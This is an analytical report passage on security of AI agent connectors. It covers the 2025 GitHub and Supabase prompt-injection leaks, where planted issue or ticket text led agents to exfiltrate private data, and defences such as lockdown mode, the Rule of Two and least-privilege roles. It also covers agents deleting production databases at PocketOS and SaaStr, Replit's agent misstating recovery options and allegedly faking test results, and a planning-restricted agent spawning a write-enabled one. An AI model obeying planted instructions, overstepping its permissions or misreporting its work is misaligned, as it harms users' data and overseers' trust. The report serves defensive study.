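Since January 2026, GitHub's server has also adjusted its tool list to the user's access token. When it starts, it checks whether the token is a "classic" one, GitHub's older type. If so, it looks up the token's scopes and leaves out tools that require scopes the token lacks. This keeps the agent from wasting calls on operations that GitHub would reject, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions, because the missing scopes already blocked those calls.

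This filter does little to separate reading from writing, because classic scopes are broad. In the README, 23 of the 30 write tools require the `repo` scope, as do the read tools `get_file_contents` and `issue_read`. A classic token that lets the agent use those two read tools also lets it merge pull requests and delete files, so the filter leaves all of these tools visible.

GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens can have narrower permissions, but the server doesn't filter the tool list to match them, so the agent sees every tool in the chosen groups. GitHub rejects any calls that the token doesn't allow. If a user signs in through OAuth, the hosted server requests extra scopes when the agent needs a tool that the user hasn't yet authorised.

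### Searching for tools on demand

Tool search keeps most definitions out of the context until the agent needs them. It works roughly like this:

1. The host, or a gateway between the host and the servers, stores all the definitions.
2. The model starts with a search function and perhaps a few common tools.
3. When a task needs something else, the model writes a short query such as "add a label to an issue".
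4. The search returns the closest matches, and their definitions enter the context.
5. The model calls one of them in the usual way.

Li and colleagues built a gateway of this kind for more than 3,000 tools. It compares the query with each tool by meaning and by the words in its name, then returns up to 15 candidates. These included the right tool 98% of the time. Compared with loading every tool, the gateway made choosing a tool 8.9 times faster and used 23.8 times fewer tokens.

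Even with a 98% success rate per search, an agent that needs ten different tools finds all ten at the first attempt only about 82% of the time, assuming each search succeeds independently. After a failed search, the agent can search again, but it may instead pick the wrong tool because it is the closest match on the list. Searches fail more often when queries use specialist vocabulary. For queries that relied on knowledge of Alibaba's products, the right recommendation came up 80.8% of the time until the team added rules for rewriting the query, which raised the figure to 99.7%.

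An agent can still call a write tool that it has to find by searching. Search may even make the agent's powers harder for the user to see, because a single search function replaces a long list that included `delete_file`. In Alibaba's gateway, a separate component limits which tools each user or agent may call, while the search only saves context and time.

Dunkel's version goes further and gives the model two functions, `search` and `execute`. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 142,000 for the full catalogue, although each search adds some text. Every action in the catalogue now reaches the host as a call to `execute`. If a user gives `execute` standing approval so that the agent can look something up, the agent can later use it to delete a record without triggering another approval prompt.

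The program behind `execute` therefore has to make the checks that the host can't. Dunkel's format lets developers label each tool as `read`, `write`, `admin` or `dangerous`, but the labels have no effect unless that program enforces them. Someone also has to look at what each operation does to label it correctly, because software can't reliably infer the label from the type of web request. A `POST` request normally changes something and a `GET` request normally only reads, but `POST /search` is a harmless lookup and `GET /admin/reset-cache` clears stored data.

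### Letting the agent write code

Agents can also write a short program that calls the tools as functions, instead of making one call at a time. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The agent first loads the tool definitions relevant to the request, then writes a program containing all the steps. A sandbox runs the program, and only the final result returns to the model's context. If the program fails, the agent reads the error, rewrites the code and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

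This helps most when a task involves a lot of data. To summarise a file of several gigabytes, the program can read and filter it inside the sandbox and return a few averages. Ordinary calls would have to pass large parts of the file through the model. Felendler and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten MCP servers, using several GPT models, and found that code used far fewer tokens and finished sooner.

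The same efficiency is a hazard with write tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to close every GitHub issue that nobody has touched for a year, but the agent reverses the date comparison and selects the active issues instead. With single calls, the host can show the first `issue_write` call, and the user may notice that the issue is from last week. A program can fetch the whole list and close 300 issues in a loop. If the host asks for approval only once, before the program runs, the user has to find the mistake by reading the code.

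Developers can put the checks inside the sandbox, so that each write function pauses for approval or stops after a set number of changes. Dunkel applies some such limits to prewritten scripts that combine several tools. The scripts can't contact other websites, they stop after 30 seconds unless the developer allows longer, and each can make only a fixed number of API calls. The system also logs every call separately. Dunkel does not claim the sandbox would withstand a script designed to break out of it.

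Code execution also gives attackers new ways to attack an agent. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 classes of attack, several of which exploit the cycle of running, failing and rewriting code. For example, a malicious server can return an error message that contains instructions, and the agent may follow them when it writes the next version of the program. Representative attacks worked against several models, but the team wrote the scenarios by hand because no suitable benchmark existed, so the results don't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice. The team proposes running the code in a tightly confined sandbox, checking it before it runs and reviewing the result afterwards. An attacker who can plant text where an agent will read it doesn't need code execution, however, as the 2025 leak through GitHub's connector involved only ordinary tool calls.

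## Data leaks through the GitHub and Supabase connectors in 2025

In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed that GitHub's connector alone could pass a user's private data to a stranger even when every tool worked as intended. In July, the security firm General Analysis showed the same for the connector of the database company Supabase. Both teams attacked their own set-ups rather than real users.

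### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) starts with a user who has connected the Claude Desktop app to GitHub and owns one public repository and several private ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in the public repository, so an attacker needs no special access to plant instructions there. The connector's access token also covers the private repositories.

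The user asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the game's open issues. The agent then did three things:

1. It fetched the list of issues, including the attacker's.
2. It followed the planted instructions and read files in the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request in the public repository that contained what it had found.

Anyone could read that pull request, which revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

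Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent at the second or third step. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The team published one successful run and no success rate, so the demonstration proves that the leak was possible but not how likely it was. Later models may resist such instructions more often, which controlled experiments can test better than a single demonstration.

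Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and offered a rule that allows only one repository per session. Software between the host and the server enforces the rule by blocking any call that names a different repository from the previous call. The rule would have stopped the agent at the second step, but it would also stop a developer from copying a bug fix from a private repository to a public one.

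Invariant Labs sells software that applies this rule, which made some readers suspicious. *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, dismissed the discovery as a configuration mistake, because GitHub's fine-grained tokens already let users choose which repositories a token covers. That is right about the demonstration, where the user wanted help with one public repository and a token for that repository alone would have left nothing private to leak. But such a token doesn't help a developer whose task needs both a public and a private repository at once.

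### What GitHub changed

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a case note from a small software project, Arora found no official reply from GitHub to the disclosure. GitHub did add several protections over the following year, each of which covers part of the route the data took.

In August 2025, GitHub's hosted server began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. If it finds one, it blocks the call unless the user chooses to go ahead. GitHub acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. The scan would not have blocked the Invariant Labs pull request, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are not credentials.

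In December, GitHub started removing hidden text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. Attackers can hide instructions in places such as invisible characters or parts of a code block that the web page doesn't display. The filter protects a user who checks an issue by eye before handing it to an agent. It would not have removed the instructions in the demonstration, because they were visible.

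The same release introduced lockdown mode, which comes closest to addressing the cause. When a user turns it on, the server returns issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories only if their author has push access (permission to change the code). Someone had proposed such a filter within days of the disclosure. The DevClass news report *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called the idea interesting but crude because it would also hide many useful contributions. Most people who report bugs in a public project don't have push access, so an agent in lockdown mode can't help the maintainer sort their reports.

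In its December announcement, GitHub named only the tools that read a single issue or pull request, but the agent in the demonstration read a list of issues. On its reference page, GitHub describes the filter more broadly, as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

Lockdown mode can also block content from trusted authors. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports an August test on two issues in a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server blocked both, although the author of the second probably had push access. According to the error message, the tester's token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions. The mode therefore suits people who maintain a public repository but is of little use for reading other people's repositories.

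GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, has since built a more flexible filter for its Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically inside a repository. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the filter ranks content by trust, with code that a maintainer has merged at the top, followed by content from project members, other contributors, and accounts with no history. The maintainer sets a minimum trust level for each workflow. An agent that edits code might see only merged material, while one that labels new issues could also see reports from past contributors. After reviewing a stranger's issue, a maintainer can raise it to the trusted level by adding a label or a thumbs-up, so useful reports can still reach the agent.

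### A support ticket and a database

In the second demonstration, a developer used the code editor Cursor as the host, with Supabase's connector attached to a database that also held support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's account. An attacker had filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, it read a private table called `integration_tokens` and added the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read with ordinary customer access.

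The agent could read the ticket, read the private table and write the reply with a single tool that runs SQL, the standard language for working with databases.

The connector reached the private table because it used the `service_role`, a database account, or role, that is exempt from row-level security. Supabase customers can set these security rules to control which rows of a table each role may see, so that a user sees only their own tickets.

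Supabase disputed part of this account in September. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer had reported a leak through the connector and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but that a connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The two accounts are compatible because the database still enforced its row-level security rules, but those rules did not apply to the connector's role.

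Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the data, and had experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. It wrote that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead.

That advice is hard for the people most at risk to follow. Supabase notes in its post that many people who build software mainly by prompting an AI have no separate development database and work directly on the live one. The company also recommended keeping approval on for each call, turning off unneeded groups of tools and logging every query. It said it planned to add access tokens with narrower permissions.

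### Why one more tool can add ten routes

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a tool that brings planted text in and a tool that sends data out. If an agent has *r* tools that read text a stranger could have written and *w* tools that can put data where a stranger could see it, there are *r* × *w* possible pairs.

Ten readers and one sender make 10 pairs. If the developer adds four more senders, there are 50 pairs. Each new sender can combine with every existing reader, so a review of the new tool alone will miss most of what changed.

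GitHub's default tool set of June 2026 has 25 read tools and 16 write tools, so at most 400 read-write pairs could leak data. The true number is lower because `get_me`, for instance, returns only the user's own details, and some write tools change things that no outsider can see.

The number of pairs of reading and sending tools shows how many combinations someone should check, but it is a poor measure of how likely a leak is. An attacker needs only one pair that works, and a single approval rule for all sending tools covers every pair. The Supabase demonstration needed only one tool, which could both read data and send it out.

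Counting write tools can also understate *w*. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, because the request can contain the data. A tool that fetches web pages doesn't change them and may be labelled "read-only", but an agent can put a customer's address in the URL it requests. Data can also leak without any tool if the host loads an image from a URL the model has written, or shows such a URL as a link and the user clicks it.

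### The lethal trifecta and its critics

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft, and users who mix their own tools can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination. When he published the idea in June 2025, Willison expected most cases to come from users who connect several services, but the GitHub and Supabase connectors each supplied all three parts by themselves.

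The advice is hard to follow for some of the uses people want most. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's private mail and can send replies. If it loses any one of these abilities, it can do much less of the job. The advice also addresses only data theft, so an agent with no way to send data out could still follow a planted instruction to overwrite a file.

Some critics would rather make attacks rarer than forbid the combination. As Willison (2025) relates, *The Economist* argued that builders should plan for tolerances and redundancy, as Victorian engineers did with materials they couldn't be sure of. He mostly agreed with the comparison, but his June essay gives a reason to doubt partial protection. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Unlike the Victorian engineers, agent builders face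 opponents who keep looking for weaknesses. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries 20 times against such a filter has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the trifecta into a design rule in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

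- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta counts a session as starting with a fresh context, since planted text can keep influencing the model for as long as it stays in the context. An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

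Either demonstration would have failed if the user had removed one property:

| Property removed | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | Hide issues from people without push access | Not possible, since the task is to read customers' tickets |
| B: private data | Limit the token to the public repository | Use a development database, or a role that can't read the private table |
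| C: change or communication | Offer only read tools, or approve each pull request | Allow only read queries, or approve each insertion |

The rule is wider than the trifecta because C includes any change, even if no data leaves. This led Willison (2025) to object, in *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B covers every system that matters to the user's security, private or not.

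This answer makes the rule stricter for connectors than it appears. A connector that can write to someone's real mailbox or code already has B and C, so it has all three as soon as it reads an untrusted message. Under Meta's reading, nearly every useful connector with write tools then needs a person to approve its writes. The rule therefore depends on that person paying attention, and Meta lists a user who blindly confirms a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail.

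Property A also depends on knowing which text to trust. A company may think of its customer database as internal even though anyone can add a record through a form on its website. An agent can make outside text harder to recognize by copying a stranger's words into a project document, where another agent later reads them as the company's own.

Meta doesn't offer the rule as protection against an agent's own mistakes. An agent with B and C but no untrusted input satisfies the rule, but it can still delete a database by accident.

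### Would read-only access have helped?

Read-only access would have blocked the attacker's route in both demonstrations, because without write tools the agent could not have opened the pull request or added the message to the ticket. When General Analysis published its findings, Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode limited to one project, and Willison credited the company for this. He still saw an enormous risk in connecting an agent to a private database, even in read-only mode, and wanted much more explicit warnings.

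Supabase agreed that prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can still pull private records into the conversation. This does little harm if only the developer sees the records and could have looked them up anyway. The harm comes when the records leave the conversation through another channel, such as a web request or a tool from a different connector.

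Narrower read access would have helped at least as much as a ban on writes. If the agent's role could read only the tickets table, the agent could not have read `integration_tokens`, so it would have had no secrets to send through any channel.

### Four places to enforce it

"Read-only" can describe four different arrangements, and they differ in what has to go wrong before a write succeeds.

| Where the limit sits | What stops a write | What can defeat it |
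|---|---|---|
| An instruction | The model chooses not to write | Planted text, or an ordinary error by the model |
| The tool list | The server offers no write tool, or rejects writes sent to a query tool | A bug in the server, or an agent that uses the token directly |
| The token's scopes | The platform refuses the request | Scopes that are too broad, or a second credential |
| The database role | The database refuses the command | A role with more rights than it needs, or a second credential |

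Instructions to the model are the easiest protection to add and the weakest. Supabase, for example, surrounds query results with warnings that tell the model to ignore commands in the data. These warnings work only if the model follows them rather than the attacker's commands.

Leaving write tools off the list works well when each tool does one thing. GitHub's read-only mode removes the tool that creates pull requests, and `issue_read` can't create one whatever inputs it receives. Databases are harder because the same SQL tool can run both reads and writes. PlanetScale, another database company, gives its connector separate tools for read and write queries, so a user can give standing approval to reading alone, as with GitHub's tools. This separation holds only if something stops the read tool from running write commands.

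Anthropic's reference Postgres server, an example connector for a widely used database, shows how a read-only restriction can fail. It offered one query tool, described as read-only. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a block of work in which Postgres refuses all changes. But it also accepted several commands in one request, so the first command could end the transaction and the second could change or delete data, which users could not tell from the "read-only" label.

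The repair took a long time to reach users. Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found it independently and sent a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. The software company Zed Industries fixed its own copy on 9 April, within a day of receiving the patch. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but the npm package that users install stayed unpatched. In August, it still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

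Similar flaws have appeared since. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains its own Postgres server, which checks each query against a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security notice from 4 September, reports that the list was incomplete, so planted text could lead to changes in a database the user had opened as read-only. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a worse result of the same kind of weakness, in which a query to a database that customers run themselves could execute commands on the machine hosting it. Users need version 1.1.7 or later to avoid both flaws.

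A limit in the token's scopes doesn't depend on the server's code for checking queries. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds and tests, lets the user decide during authorisation whether the connector may write. If the token carries no write permission, the platform refuses every write made with it, even one that bypasses the server. This works best when the platform's scopes are narrow and the user reads the request. In its *Official Technical Assessment* of GitHub's connector, Defra, the UK's environment department, considers the connector's security entirely dependent on the credential it receives and warns of "scope creep" among users who grant permissions out of habit.

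For a connector that runs SQL, the database role is the strongest of the four. AWS recommends a dedicated role with only the rights the connector needs, so that the database enforces the limit on every query. A role for reading can only connect and select from the necessary tables, and its transactions are read-only by default. The role can also limit what the agent reads. In a report on a flaw in another connector, Postgres MCP Pro, Forkast advises using a role that cannot read files on the database server.

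A restricted database role can still do some damage. In Anthropic's Postgres server, calls from different users could share one connection to the database. Datadog Security Labs showed that a caller without write permission could change a setting on that connection so that everyone else's queries failed if they took longer than a millisecond. The patched version opens a new connection for each call and accepts only one command at a time.

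### A read-only connector can leak through another one

Each of the four limits applies only to its own connector. Suppose a developer connects a support database through a read-only role and GitHub with write tools. The agent follows an instruction planted in a customer's ticket, reads other customers' records and posts them in a public GitHub issue. The read-only role doesn't prevent this, because the agent only reads from the database. GitHub receives a normal request from a user who is allowed to create issues.

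Suppose the database connector has ten readers and no senders, so it has no reader-sender pairs. The other connector has two readers and four senders, which makes eight pairs. Together they have twelve readers and four senders, which makes 48 pairs. Forty of those pairs cross from one connector to the other, and neither company would find them by testing only its own product.

Planted text can also pass through other systems before it reaches the agent. Willison (2025) describes an attack by Zenity Labs, a security company, on an agent in Cursor. Many companies link their Zendesk help desk to Jira, a tool for tracking work, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. The attacker therefore only had to send an email. A developer who trusts Jira because outsiders have no accounts there could still give the agent text that an outsider wrote.

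Preventing such a leak requires a component that monitors calls to both connectors and records where the data came from. This can be the host or a gateway that all calls pass through. One method is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them before each call. GitHub Next describes integrity labels, which record how far to trust the source, and secrecy labels, which record who may see the data. An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy label and may write only to places cleared for the same secret. A public pull request has no such clearance, so the system would block the last step of the Invariant Labs demonstration even if the user had permanently approved every tool.

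GitHub has built only part of this. Its Agentic Workflows enforce integrity labels, but GitHub Next says they track secrecy without acting on it, so they cannot yet prevent leaks between repositories. It plans to extend the controls to other services, such as Jira and Slack. GitHub's connector also has a component from May 2026, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), that defines labels for marking tool results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted. The component leaves enforcement to a separate service.

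Microsoft proposes a similar division of work, in which tools pass labels from their inputs to their results and a policy engine decides whether the next call may run. The scheme treats links to unapproved websites as public channels, so it would also cover the web requests that a list of write tools leaves out. It depends on correct labels, because the policy engine will let the agent post a table of customer records if a database connector marks the table as public.

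## The database deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS

An agent can destroy data even when no attacker has planted instructions. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 when a coding agent tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, even though its user had told it not to change anything.

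### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud host Railway. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
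2. It decided to solve this by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
4. It sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API with that token and the ID of a production volume.

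Railway's API carried out the request at once. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterward that doesn't match how it arrived at the action. The token and the request are better established, because Railway confirmed both in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its response written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

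The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and described 23 April as the day before the deletion. Some reports, such as ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), wrongly give the date as "Friday, April 25".

That Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, which left out every reservation and new account from the previous three months. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, the payment service, but no longer had accounts.

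Railway later recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, written 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS was running again on its old backup, but recovering the complete data took longer.

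Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API request also triggered a deletion of the customer's own backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't say in the post which copy Railway restored.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same API function. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer described deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. Crane's post, by contrast, drew 4.5 million views by ChatAI's count, and PocketOS got its data back, but customers can't safely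 plan on a recovery that the platform performs at its own discretion.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

Railway has a connector, but the agent sent its request to the API from the command line instead, so a shorter list of connector tools would not have stopped it. Abdelwahab's claim that the connector's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" can be true only of calls that go through the connector. With the connector, users sign in through a browser and choose which projects to open to the agent, so they don't need to keep a long-lived token on disk. But an agent that can run commands can still use an older token that someone created for another purpose and left in a file.

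Railway would have refused the deletion if the agent's token could only manage domains. Crane says no such token existed, because Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope did exist. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. It also offers OAuth, with individual permissions, for outside apps that act for a user. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

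The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but PocketOS needed a limit on what its token could do there. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so a token that manages them needs access to production. If Crane is right that Railway didn't limit tokens by operation, such a token could also delete the production volume. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

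PocketOS also had separate environments, and the agent was working in staging, the one meant for tests. The separation failed because the agent could reach a credential that worked in both staging and production. If the computer had held only a staging token, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. But the agent's explanation doesn't make clear whether the two environments shared a volume. If they did, a staging token might have been enough to delete the live data.

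Delayed deletion would have limited the loss to a short outage. Under this approach, the platform takes data out of use immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway extended the same window to its API within a week, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It now delays the deletion of backups too.

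The recovery window has to be longer than the time people take to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the data is lost if the window is shorter than 64 hours. PocketOS's deletion also happened on a Friday afternoon, but its customers needed the records the next morning.

A waiting period also gives little protection if the agent can skip it to finish a clean-up. Railway appears to have blocked this. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a support thread from August, a customer who wanted a volume deleted immediately received an automated reply saying that nobody, including Railway's staff, could shorten the waiting period.

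Getting the data back can still be difficult. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes another Railway customer's attempt in July. The customer attached a volume awaiting deletion to a running service, and the command reported success, but the files stayed unreadable and the volume was still scheduled for deletion on the same date. Teams that rely on delayed deletion would benefit from practising recovery on data they don't need.

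Delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't help if the agent logs in to the database and empties its tables, because the volume is never deleted. A backup protects against this if the agent can't delete it with the same credential. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so one request removed both. But a copy in another city would have been no safer if the same token could erase it. With a separate daily backup, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another Railway customer described adding a second backup system to a project after reading Crane's post.

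Crane also wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests having someone type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be weak protection against an agent that uses the API. The PocketOS agent had already supplied the volume's ID and could have supplied the name just as easily. A message to a person's phone would have worked better, as long as it identified the volume as the live bookings database. If the message had described it as a staging volume, as the agent believed it was, Crane might well have approved the deletion.

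Requiring confirmation can disrupt ordinary software, because many companies run scripts at night that create and delete volumes with nobody present to confirm. Abdelwahab points out that such scripts rely on the API to act on any authorised request. Delayed deletion lets the scripts keep working, which may be why Railway chose it.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an app with it during a 12-day experiment in July 2025 when the agent deleted the app's database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

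Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Most companies enforce a freeze technically, for example by locking the main copy of the code. Lemkin declared his only in his conversation with the agent, which kept its write access. He could not enforce the freeze because Replit then had no mode in which the agent could discuss plans without being able to change the live app.

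Lemkin's agent also had direct access to live data because, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* (2025), Replit apps used a single database for development and for real customers. PocketOS had separate environments, but its token worked across them. In Lemkin's app, even a token limited to the database the agent was working on would have reached the live records.

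The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that the company had backups and that restoring them took one click. The data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did this manually, while HackerNoon credits Replit.

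SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so it may have guessed. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered both ignorance and fabrication. According to NDTV (2025), he also accused the agent of covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and of lying about the results of its software tests, which missing documentation does not explain well.

False statements about recovery are particularly harmful when deletion is delayed. If an agent tells its user that the data is gone for good, the user may stop trying to recover it before the 48 hours run out. A Railway employee told antjanlaban that when someone deletes a volume through the dashboard, the company emails the owner a restoration link, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent to know what is recoverable.

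Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and announced changes within 72 hours. Replit made four main ones:

- It began giving each app separate development and production databases, initially as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.
- It improved its rollback system.
- It announced a planning-only mode, in which users can talk through changes without risking the live app.
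- It improved the agent's access to Replit's documentation, as Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* summarises the company's own post.

Separate databases address the cause most directly, since the agent can then make its mistakes on test data. Changes still have to reach the live database eventually. Replit's current documentation says that before they do, the platform flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of the live database.

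Rollback is useful, but Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), warned that it undid everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. A user who discovers a deletion after two days of good work has to copy that work out before rolling back or lose it.

### Counting the incidents

Nobody publishes a reliable count of databases that agents have deleted. The most systematic count covers a broader category. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases in which an AI system seemed to act against its user's intentions or to conceal what it was doing. They found 698 between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, by this method:

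1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned an AI system together with scheming or a strong reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence for which ordinary error was the less plausible explanation. There were 895 posts with at least that score.
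4. The team merged posts about the same event and left out experiments.

On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have excluded most of the incidents.

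The collection includes several deletions. In one, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a company's whole production infrastructure, including 2.5 years of student submissions. In another, Google's Antigravity coding tool erased an entire drive of photographs and client work after a user asked it to clear a cache. In a case relevant to planning-only modes like Replit's, a Gemini agent restricted to planning reportedly started a second agent with write permission and used it to make the changes.

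Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing discussion of AI therefore doesn't explain the rise by itself. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year.

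Other catalogues collect different things:

- METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents (almost all of them Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that asked to stay anonymous. It chose the most interesting cases from its tests and left out others.
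- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms of every kind involving AI, added 148 entries from May to July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*. The Replit deletion is its Incident 1152.
- The OECD's monitor finds its cases in news articles, as explained in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It can therefore miss a deletion that no journalist covers.

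None of these sources can give an incident rate, because that requires knowing how many chances there were for an incident to occur, such as the number of sessions in which an agent was able to delete something. If people ran 3 million such sessions in a month, 319 incidents would mean a rate of about one in 10,000, but with 300 million sessions the rate would be about one in a million. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this denominator and note that AI companies' internal monitoring could supply base rates.

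The trend is also hard to interpret without a count of total agent use. Stein's download figures suggest that agents were spreading rapidly, so the number of incidents could rise even if each session became safer.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. A developer whose employer forbids sharing screenshots won't post one, and a user may never notice that an agent deleted an old file, so the true number is almost certainly higher than the reported one. Some posts, however, may be fake or exaggerated. *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical essay from October 2026, adds that sessions without incident go unreported because they have no news value, so readers of incident reports overestimate the danger. That is a fair warning about judging frequency from headlines, but it doesn't reduce the documented losses.

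### The model or the permissions

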